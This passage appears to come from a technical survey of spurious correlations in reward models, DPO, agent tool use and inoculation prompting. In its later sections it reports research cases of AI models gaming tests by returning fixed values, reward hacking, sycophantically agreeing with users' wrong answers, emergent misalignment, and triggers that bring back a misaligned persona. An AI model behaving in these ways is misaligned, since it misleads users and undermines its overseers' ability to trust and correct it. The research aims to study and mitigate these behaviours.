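Two groups of Skywork pairs illustrate the formula. OffsetBias pairs were written to counter style bias, often with a long but unhelpful rejected response. For chat questions, their average susceptibility is +0.026 on Easy and −0.074 on Hard. With a simplified target of 1 for Easy and −1 for Hard, and without the correction, their score is $0.026 + 0.074 = 0.100$, so their weight goes up. In Magpie-Ultra pairs, the preferred response comes from a model trained to follow instructions and the rejected one from a model without that training. Their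 averages are −0.012 on Easy and −0.005 on Hard, which gives a score of $-0.012 + 0.005 = -0.007$. These pairs help on both, but they lose weight because they help more on Easy.

A weight can also be negative. When one was, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. This reversed the recorded preference in 5.3% of the pairs, or about 4,000. They then trained a new reward model on the weighted data for only one pass, which made it less likely that the model would memorize the pairs and the weights would lose their effect.

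They also tried a finer target, with separate losses for five kinds of prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. They used RewardBench 2 to check the results on other data.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
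| Patterning, fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Training with three losses raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points and lowered accuracy on Easy by 14.0. Accuracy on Normal, where style can't help or mislead, fell slightly. The new model therefore relied less on style but didn't get better at judging content. On chat questions, accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, close to the model's accuracy on Easy, but on programming questions it hardly changed.

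SteerRM's best reported gains on Hard were 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 when it also used RM-Bench to find the features, but these were for other reward models. SteerRM needs no training, whereas estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. However, Wang and colleagues could reuse the weights they computed for the 9-billion-parameter model, which raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one. For a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6).

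A simple rule based on length did not reproduce the result. The patterning weights correlated at only −0.23 with how much longer the preferred response was. When Wang and colleagues made the weights depend on length alone, accuracy was 46.3% on Easy and 72.0% on Hard, so the model was now strongly biased against elaborate answers. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. They did not tune the strength of this rule, though, and a weaker version might have done better.

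The evidence is also limited because Wang and colleagues took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench, and looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. The formula assumes small changes, but their weights were far too large for that assumption to hold, so the theory supports the direction of the change but not its size. They did not train a language model with the new reward model, so it is unknown whether doing so would improve the language model's responses.

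Better data has so far raised scores on this benchmark much more. The Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scored 86.5% on Hard, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor. But the same model penalized long correct answers in Fein and colleagues' test, so a high score on Hard doesn't rule out a bias against long answers.

### One bias in place of another

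Patterning also made the reward model much worse at judging responses to questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is a real answer, and the wrong one is usually a short refusal. Weakening the model's preference for long responses made it tend to favor refusals, and its accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

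Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had a negative weight, so the model learned to prefer the refusal in those pairs. Length explained only about 60% of the reduction in weight. When they reset these weights to 1 and trained again, accuracy on the harmless questions rose to 83.0%, and the overall gain on Hard comparisons was still 14.6 points. The finer target avoided most of the problem without resetting the weights, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

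Other biases persist even in reward models whose developers have worked on length bias. All five models in Fein and colleagues' study preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" added. When the correct answer contained such a phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Removing a single direction from the model's internal vector reduced this bias, as it had for length.

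The same approach did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the response that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a direction for agreement reduced this error but had drawbacks, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The models also tended to favor or penalize text typical of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, and they probably have too many sources for one direction to capture.

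Very little data can also create a bias. Li and colleagues added pairs of responses with identical content to a preference dataset and labeled the version with bold text or a list as better. These pairs made up 2.1% of the training data, but the plain reward model scored bold text higher in 89.0% of cases and lists higher in 92.5%. Their method brought both figures close to 50%. Such pairs probably have a large effect because the responses differ only in format, so the model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding the format.

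In another experiment by Li and colleagues, penalizing two biases together reduced both, but each by less than a penalty for that bias alone. They put "Yes, you are right." at the start of one response in 40% of the training pairs, more often the preferred one, then tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse response. The plain model chose correctly in 82.6% of cases, a model with a penalty for the phrase in 88.6%, and a model with penalties for both the phrase and length in 84.4%. The correlation with length was 0.48 for the plain model, 0.42 with only the length penalty and 0.44 with both penalties.

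## Preference training of the language model itself

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips RLHF's reward model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. The model can still learn the same shortcuts, but there is no separate reward score to correct for length, so a fix has to change the pairs or the loss.

### The preference margin

DPO compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, usually the same language model before preference training. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability from the reference model, DPO treats the change between them as a reward:

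$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the margin in place of the difference in scores. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10, the margin is 2. In a 200-token response, a rise of 10 requires each token's probability to increase by only about 5% on average, so small changes in style can produce a large margin.

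As in a reward model, the gradient is larger for pairs that the model gets wrong. It is 0.88 for a margin of −2 and 0.12 for a margin of 2. This doesn't prevent shortcuts, since classifiers learned to rely on "nobody" when trained with a loss that has the same property.

In some preference datasets, a spurious correlation has no exceptions. One simple way to make pairs is to take every preferred response from one language model and every rejected response from a weaker one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares such data with pairs from a larger pool of models, ranked by a judge. With a single pair of models, the margin and the accuracy on training pairs rose without a matching improvement in the trained model. The likely reason is that DPO learned to recognize the stronger model's writing habits, which identify the preferred response in every pair. Upweighting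 can't help here, because no pair has a rejected response with those habits.

### Comparing three training methods

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good responses, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which uses responses labeled individually as good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. The tests used artificial versions of mathematical reasoning, instruction-following with constraints, and question answering from documents, with a spurious correlation in either 10% or 90% of the data.

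Training on more spurious examples often, but not always, made the models worse. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended on a long context. No method was best in every case, and the ranking depended on both the task and the type of correlation.

One difference between the losses may contribute to this. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate everything in a good response, including an irrelevant phrase. In DPO, a phrase that appears in both responses largely cancels out of the margin, but a phrase that appears mainly in preferred responses is rewarded directly. DPO would therefore be less likely than supervised fine-tuning to reinforce cues shared by both responses, but more likely to reinforce cues found mainly in the preferred ones.

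### When the reliance survives unlimited data

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that DPO would generally keep relying on a spurious feature however much data it had. They study a simplified model that scores a response by a weighted sum of features, where training can change the weights but not the features. They call a feature causal if it helps determine how good the response is, and spurious otherwise.

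Take quality $c$ as the only causal feature and length $s$ as the only spurious one. If $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ are the differences between the preferred and the rejected response, the margin is

$$m = \beta\,(\theta_c\,\Delta c + \theta_s\,\Delta s)$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_s$ are the changes in the two weights since the start of training. For small margins, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, $\sigma(m) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{m}{4}$. With unlimited data, the best weight on length is then

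$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{E[\Delta c^2]\,E[\Delta s] - E[\Delta c\,\Delta s]\,E[\Delta c]}{E[\Delta c^2]\,E[\Delta s^2] - E[\Delta c\,\Delta s]^2}$$

This is their general formula written out for two features. The term with $E[\Delta s]$ is the mean bias, which is positive if preferred responses are longer on average. The term with $E[\Delta c\,\Delta s]$ is what they call leakage, which arises when differences in length and quality are correlated.

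In an invented example, both features have a mean square of 1 and an average product of 0.5, and the preferred response leads on average by 0.4 in quality and 0.3 in length. In units of $2/\beta$, the best weights are 0.33 on quality and 0.13 on length. If preferred responses were no longer than rejected ones on average, leakage alone would give length a weight of −0.27. The model would learn to favor short responses, because good responses tend to be long in these data but length doesn't help a response win.

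The weight on length is zero only if the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly, as they would here with an average length lead of 0.2. Moya and colleagues therefore state in their theorem that a spurious weight "generically" remains. But the terms do cancel in an important case, when people judge quality alone and prefer the better response with probability $\sigma(k\,\Delta c)$, where $\Delta c$ is now its lead in quality and $k$ is a constant. A DPO model with no weight on length can then match these probabilities exactly, and no other weights have a lower expected loss. A correlation between length and quality therefore isn't enough by itself to make the model's reliance on length permanent.

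It can still make the model rely on spurious features temporarily. When Moya and colleagues simulated labels of this kind, the spurious weights first rose too high and then drifted down. After 15,000 steps they were still above the predicted value, and the margins had grown too large for the linear approximation to hold. Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers, which took longer to learn the exceptions in MNLI than the typical pairs.

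The model's reliance on length is permanent in two common situations. People may give some credit for length itself, or length may carry information about quality that the model can't find in the other features. In either case, more data from the same source reduces only the estimation error, bringing the weights closer to an optimum that still relies on length.

The remaining weight on length does harm only when the correlation changes. If longer responses stop being better, length adds noise to the model's choices. If the correlation reverses, the part of the average margin that came from length changes sign, so the margin falls by twice the size of that part.

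The exact results depend on the strong assumptions that the features stay fixed during training and the margins stay small. A language model can learn new features, which this theory leaves out. The straight-line approximation to $\sigma$ is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, but by about 0.12 at a margin of 2.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses to the ordinary preference data. Each response in a pair is labeled the winner half the time, either because the label is drawn at random or because the pair is included in both orders. The DPO loss stays the same.

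If both orders of a tie are in the data, the average loss on them is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

At a margin of 0, both terms are $\log 2$, so the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 in one order and 2.13 in the other, an average of 1.13. A margin of −2 gives the same average. Favoring the right response lowers the loss by less than favoring the wrong one raises it, so training pushes the margin towards zero.

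The two responses in a tie are equally good, so in the simplified model their causal features cancel and only spurious features contribute to the margin. Shrinking the margin therefore shrinks the spurious weights. The table continues the example with quality and length. In the last row, the squared length differences in the ties average five times those in the ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
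|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 30% ties, same length differences | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 30% ties, larger length differences | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The weight on quality rises towards 0.40, the value it would have if the model had no access to length. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five causal and five spurious features. Their general proof that ties reduce spurious weights needs one more condition, which rules out sets of ties that strengthen the pull towards some spurious features while weakening it towards others.

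### Choosing hotels

To test tie training on a language model, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels for a traveler. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also included irrelevant attributes, such as street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees. In the 5,000 ordinary training pairs, these irrelevant attributes correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's quality.

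They built ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality. In the "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, got the best values for all the irrelevant attributes and the other got the worst. In the "non-informative" ties, these attributes followed quality as usual, so the two hotels differed little. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pairs where the correlation was the same as in training, absent or reversed. Ties made up 30% of the training data in the last two rows.

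| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With non-informative ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With informative ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 23 points on the test where the correlation was reversed and didn't lower it where the correlation was kept. The models trained with ties had about 2,100 more pairs, but the extra data can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie. In separate runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64% to about 75% when 10% of the training pairs were ties.

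The simple theory doesn't fully explain these results. A model with a small remaining preference for the spurious attributes should do worse when the correlation is reversed than when it is absent, but the model trained on informative ties did better when it was reversed. The test sets may differ in difficulty, or the model may have learned something more complicated than a smaller weight on those attributes.

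The task is also artificial. A newer building or a larger staff could well make a real hotel better, but the researchers defined these attributes as irrelevant. They have not yet shown that tie training reduces sycophancy or excessive length in a model trained on real preferences.

### More data with the same shortcut

In a separate experiment, Moya and colleagues tested whether more data would stop a neural network from relying on a shortcut. They used a fixed random network to mix causal and spurious features, so that the model being trained could not access them separately, and reversed the spurious correlation in the test data. With ordinary pairs only, accuracy stayed at about 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only with training sets of around 32,000 pairs or more.

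The experiment's settings suggest why more data didn't help. Each of the ten causal features appears to have been the response's true quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The main shortcut was six times the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.15. Averaging all ten causal features would have given a measure of quality with about twelve times as much error as the shortcut. Relying on the shortcut would therefore still have helped a model predict the preferences, however many pairs it was trained on.

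The test is therefore a clear but rather extreme example of permanent reliance. In real preference data, length usually predicts quality much less well than the content of the response does.

### Who decides that two responses are equal?

One objection to tie training is that it changes the dataset to weaken the correlation, and any method would look good if it could add examples where the shortcut fails. A more serious objection is that someone has to recognize when two responses are equally good. If a judge mistakes surface appeal for quality, the pairs labeled as ties will contain the same mistake.

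The researchers answer the first objection by arguing that adding ties is an unusually easy change, because nobody has to name or measure the spurious feature. If tied responses happen to differ in tone, layout and length, balanced labels discourage reliance on all three. Annotators could mark pairs as "about equally good", or a language model could rewrite a response in many ways and a judge could check that its quality hasn't changed.

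They accept the second objection as a limit. Tie training can't make a model better than the best judge available. It could still help if a quick look at a response agrees fairly well with its true quality and a long inspection agrees better. Two responses that remain tied after the long inspection will often differ in how good they look at first glance, so training on such pairs should reduce the model's reliance on first impressions. Errors that the long inspection misses would remain.

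Spurious features are most likely to sway a judge when two responses are almost equal. If a judge who slightly favors longer answers looked more closely at ties and tried to pick the better response, those choices would add to the bias. Balanced labels avoid this risk because they don't require the judge to choose between the responses.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating a model's factual knowledge, instead adds pairs labeled in one direction, chosen so that their average style bias cancels the bias in the ordinary pairs. Random labels leave that bias in place and only increase the loss when the model uses it. Cancelling the average does not prevent leakage, though. In the example with quality and length, an average length difference of zero still left a weight of −0.27. The method therefore relies on stopping training before leakage has much effect.

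### Selecting the useful ties

The model learns nothing from a tie whose margin is already zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) proposed training on ordinary pairs first and using the resulting model to choose the ties. They create candidate ties by changing the style of a preferred response, while trying to keep its content the same, and pairing the new version with the original.

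The most exact selection rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. This depends on the tie's margin and on how the other weights would adjust, which is expensive to compute for a large model. A cheaper rule picks the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. If the spurious differences between tied responses follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

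$$m \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a margin of 2 then counts about twelve times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. Computing the margins only requires running the trained model and the reference model on each response. Moya and colleagues report that in linear models, neural networks and language models, both rules reduced reliance on spurious correlations about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

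The theory assumes that each tie has a small, separate effect. In practice, training on one tie also shrinks the margin of another with the same difference in style, so their effects overlap. Some ties can even increase the model's reliance on spurious features, because reducing one spurious weight may cause the model to raise another.

Selecting by margin can also pick faulty pairs, just as the examples that the first model got wrong in Just Train Twice included mislabeled ones. If a rewrite accidentally removes an important fact, the model may correctly prefer the original by a large margin. The rule would then select this pair first, and balanced labels would train the model to ignore the missing fact.

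### Group weights in DPO

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the earlier reweighting methods. It applies Group DRO's weights to DPO, but its groups are people with different preferences, such as survey respondents from different countries. Ordinary DPO can fit the majority and neglect everyone else. Adding the weights improved results for the worst-served groups.

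If two countries prefer different answers, neither preference is a mistake, and a single model may have to compromise. This is a different problem from a spurious correlation. To use the method against a length shortcut, someone would first have to identify the shortcut and then group the preference pairs by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter.

Group weights increase the influence of pairs in which the shorter response won, so they help only if the data contain such pairs. Training on ties can supply evidence against a shortcut even when the original data contain none, as with pairs from two fixed language models. Too much weight on the exceptions can turn a preference for long responses into a preference for short ones, as happened when Wang and colleagues weighted reward-model pairs by length alone. Extra ties don't push the model toward preferring short responses, because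 the loss on a tie is lowest when the model has no preference between the two responses.

Ties may also keep their effect for longer than example weights, which can stop mattering once a model fits every ordinary pair. No model can fit a tie that appears in both orders, because any margin other than zero raises the average loss. If each tie appears only once, with a random label, the model could memorize the labels, and much of the protection might fade. The hotel experiment used random labels but only one pass through the data, so it did not test this.

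## Fine-tuning on open-ended tasks

Each pair in preference training at least shows which of two responses people prefer. An agent that works through several steps often gets a single reward at the end, and a model trained to imitate whole responses gets no information about which parts to copy. Either can learn an unwanted habit along with the task.

### Calling a tool because of a cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can call a web search or a Python interpreter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 mathematics questions, where Python is. Every factual question also carried a cue that had no bearing on whether search was necessary. The cue was a line giving a made-up web index number as the source, the tag "[REFERENCE]", or an instruction to mark the final answer in a certain format, with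 a separate training run for each.

The agent made eight attempts at each question. An attempt earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Searching often helped with the factual questions, so the agent learned to search. The cue was present every time it searched.

Yang and colleagues then gave the agent mathematics questions with and without the cue. If $x$ is the question, $a$ the cue and $\pi$ the rate at which the agent calls the search tool, the effect of the cue is

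$$\Delta = \pi(\text{search} \mid x, a) - \pi(\text{search} \mid x)$$

The table shows search rates in percent. The mathematics questions used in training come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems the agent had not seen.

| Cue | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
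| "[REFERENCE]" | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
| Answer format | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

For agents trained without any cue, adding one at test time raised the rate by less than two points.

Accuracy alone can hide this behavior. On GSM8K, the web index cue raised the search rate by 39 points but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent can ignore a useless search result and still solve the problem. The answer format cue lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop is larger than the rise in searches, so the searches can't explain all of it.

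Cues for the other tool had little effect. When Yang and colleagues put code-related cues on the mathematics questions in training, the agent did not learn to call Python on factual questions. They argue that a cue can become associated only with a well-learned habit. During training, accuracy rose by about 30 points on factual questions but barely changed on DeepMath. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool, but they tested only two tools, with one training run per condition.

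Some training questions had the answer format cue but did not call for search. When these exceptions made up 20% of the questions with the cue, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 30%, it had no effect. Yang and colleagues did not test whether giving more weight to a smaller share of exceptions would also help. If exceptions made up 10% of the questions with the cue, counting each one about four times would give them about 30% of the total weight. This might not work as well as having more exceptions, since repeated examples add no variety.

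### Rewarding necessary tool use

Yang and colleagues' own remedy adds a penalty for each unnecessary tool call. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, sees the question, the tool and what the agent typed into it, and decides whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. If $u$ is the number of calls it considers unnecessary, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,u$$

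Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct, but four include a needless search. With the ordinary reward, all eight score 1, so training doesn't favor the attempts without a search. With the penalty, the four that searched score 0.5 and the others 1, so training makes searching less likely.

After training with this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics questions, with or without the cue. Its accuracy did not fall.

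It is less clear whether the agent learned to judge when a question needs a search or simply became reluctant to search. The training data contained no mathematics questions with the cue, so the penalty could not act on that combination directly. Results on factual questions would help distinguish the two possibilities, but Yang and colleagues report this reward's effect only on mathematics, where never searching is ideal. The definition of necessity adds to the concern about reluctance, because a "competent model" may know facts that a 7-billion-parameter agent has to look up.

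An agent can also pick up a spurious correlation after training, from its own stored experience. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests agents that save notes on past tasks and retrieve them later. In one example, the agent retrieves notes that mention a microwave during heating tasks, and it starts going to the microwave whenever a note mentions one. With Qwen3.6-27B on simulated household tasks, the memory system A-Mem raised accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%, but also raised the rate of spurious reasoning in cases like this from 10.6% to 39.5%. The agent's later actions produce new notes, which can reinforce the error. Reweighting training examples can't correct this because the error is in the notes, so the paper proposes changing how the system stores and ranks them.

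### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model with an added instruction that asks for a trait they don't want, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in October 2025, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

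In Tan and colleagues' simplest test, every training response was both in Spanish and in all caps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these responses with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish", then tested it without that instruction. It answered in all-caps English 35% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 75% of the time when the prompt also included "Be concise". When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without all caps at least 96% of the time.

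Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of a response a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The gradient on that word's score is −0.99 without the instruction and −0.05 with it. The capital letters remain surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

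Another experiment supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" speaks German. The instruction "You are Alice" then inoculated the model against learning German from new data, but it failed on a model that had not learned about Alice.

Wichers and colleagues describe the effect with a formula. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows a trait:

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

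$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the levels without the instruction, before and after fine-tuning. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the level in the training responses, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level the original model reaches when given the instruction. The factor $k$ is the share of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts. For example, if the original model is at 10 on a scale of 100, the data are at 80 and $k$ is 1, ordinary fine-tuning brings the model to 80. If an instruction raises the original model to 70, the gap to the data is 10, so fine-tuning with that instruction brings the model to 20.

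The same formula applies to traits the developers want. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training removed almost all of the learned brevity but kept most of the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful instead, asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, because the original model became more empathetic when asked to be playful.

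### Results on reviews, code and misaligned behavior

In one classification experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2, a spurious correlation that the test data reversed. Because the training data contained no exceptions, reweighting would have had no examples to upweight. Telling the model during training that "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance were much less effective.

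In another experiment, the base version of Qwen 2 7B was fine-tuned on programs that pass the one visible test by returning a fixed value. With two of four instructions that asked for this kind of cheating, the model wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, even though every training example cheated.

The formula doesn't explain this last result. None of the instructions made the original model cheat, so $T_{\text{prompted}}$ was no higher than $T_{\text{before}}$, and by the formula they should have worked no better than unrelated instructions, but they worked much better. The model may have learned to connect the cheating with the instruction during fine-tuning. In four other cases, instructions that brought out the trait more strongly in the original model worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

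Small changes in an instruction's wording can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at keeping a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broader harm in GPT-4.1, but the model still wrote insecure code.

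Anthropic has used the method in reinforcement learning for production models. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers reported 75–90% less emergent misalignment from reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task).

### Traits that return under other prompts

The trait can come back when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They trained ten more models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of responses when the test prompt left out the instruction. Including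 it raised the rate to close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked, far higher than without inoculation.

Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different training instruction suppressed the persona much more reliably. In models inoculated against misalignment from insecure code, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also produced misaligned answers.

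These tests mostly trained models on responses they had not written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which might reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 or by another model. When they restored the training instruction, about 12% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 22% if the other model had. When GPT-4.1 had been trained on its own answers, instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction had no effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

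A newly invented word doesn't avoid the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses such a word in the training instruction, and all three test prompts containing it increased misalignment. Negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often increased it too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes further training that teaches the model to give its normal responses even when the instruction is present.

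### The parallel with a bias-only model

Inoculation prompting resembles training with a bias-only model because in both, something present only during training accounts for the unwanted pattern. Neither of the 2025 papers cites the work on bias-only models. Riché and colleagues cite *Just Train Twice* and Group DRO, and they explain inoculation similarly, writing that supplying the trait during training "partially explains the task data".

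We can write the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the instruction $s$ as

$$\log \pi(y \mid s,x) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + \big[\log \pi(y \mid s,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term on the right describes the model as people will use it. The bracket is what the instruction adds, and it replaces $\log b$ in the product of experts. If the bracket accounts for the Spanish in the training responses, the first term doesn't have to account for it.

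However, a bias-only model is separate and usually fixed, while both terms here depend on the same parameters. Training can therefore lower the loss by increasing the bracketed term, which teaches the model to show the trait whenever the prompt contains something like the instruction. The model keeps this association after the instruction is removed, which would explain why the trait returns under similar prompts.

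The two methods also treat exceptions differently. A bias-only model makes a separate prediction for each example, so it can identify those where the shortcut fails. An inoculation instruction is usually the same for every example, but someone who knows which examples show the trait can add the instruction only to those. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French, with an instruction to speak Spanish added only to the Spanish half. The model learned to answer in French.

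The problem in the empathy example also arises with the product of experts when its independence assumption fails. In both methods, if the unwanted feature carries information about the wanted one, training against the unwanted feature also weakens the wanted one.

Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapters are closer to a bias-only model. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model. Riché and colleagues train one adapter on responses that show only the unwanted trait, freeze it, train a second adapter on the actual task with the first attached, and then discard the first. The two adapters combine inside the network, so their effects don't simply multiply the output probabilities as they would in a product of experts.

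This also works for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one test, the training responses were French text in a cipher that the model could not write on request. When an adapter supplied the cipher during training, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect in any setup, so attaching extra weights isn't enough on its own.

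In three setups where prompting left hidden triggers, Riché and colleagues found none with the basic adapter. They also found none with an automated search, which they consider weak evidence. On average over nine setups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but preserved less of the wanted one than prompting did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less, and they brought back some triggers. These averages are very uncertain.

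### Prior knowledge and measurement

The remedies differ in what someone has to know about the unwanted pattern before training.

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-necessity reward | which decision may go wrong, and a judge for it | the cue |
| Inoculation prompt | a description of the trait | examples of the trait alone |
| Inoculation adapter | examples of the trait alone | a prompt that brings it out |

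The description in a prompt can leave out some details. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in the user's message. An instruction that mentioned malicious behavior after "an unusual token" protected the model without naming the trigger. Saying only that the model was learning "an unusual behaviour" was much less effective. Naming the intended feature also helped when researchers trained classifiers on two competing features, but this requires knowing what the model should learn rather than what it shouldn't.

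Success is easiest to measure for tool use, because researchers can count the calls with and without the cue. For misaligned behavior, Tan and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as what the model would wish for. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They excluded answers that scored below 30 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 50 for alignment.

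Riché and colleagues measure how much of the unwanted change a method prevents:

$$S = \frac{u_{\text{plain}} - u_{\text{method}}}{u_{\text{plain}} - u_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $u$ is how often the model shows the unwanted trait, measured after plain fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with the method, and before any fine-tuning. A method that stopped the model from learning anything would get a perfect score of 1, so the evaluation also measures how well the model learned the wanted trait.

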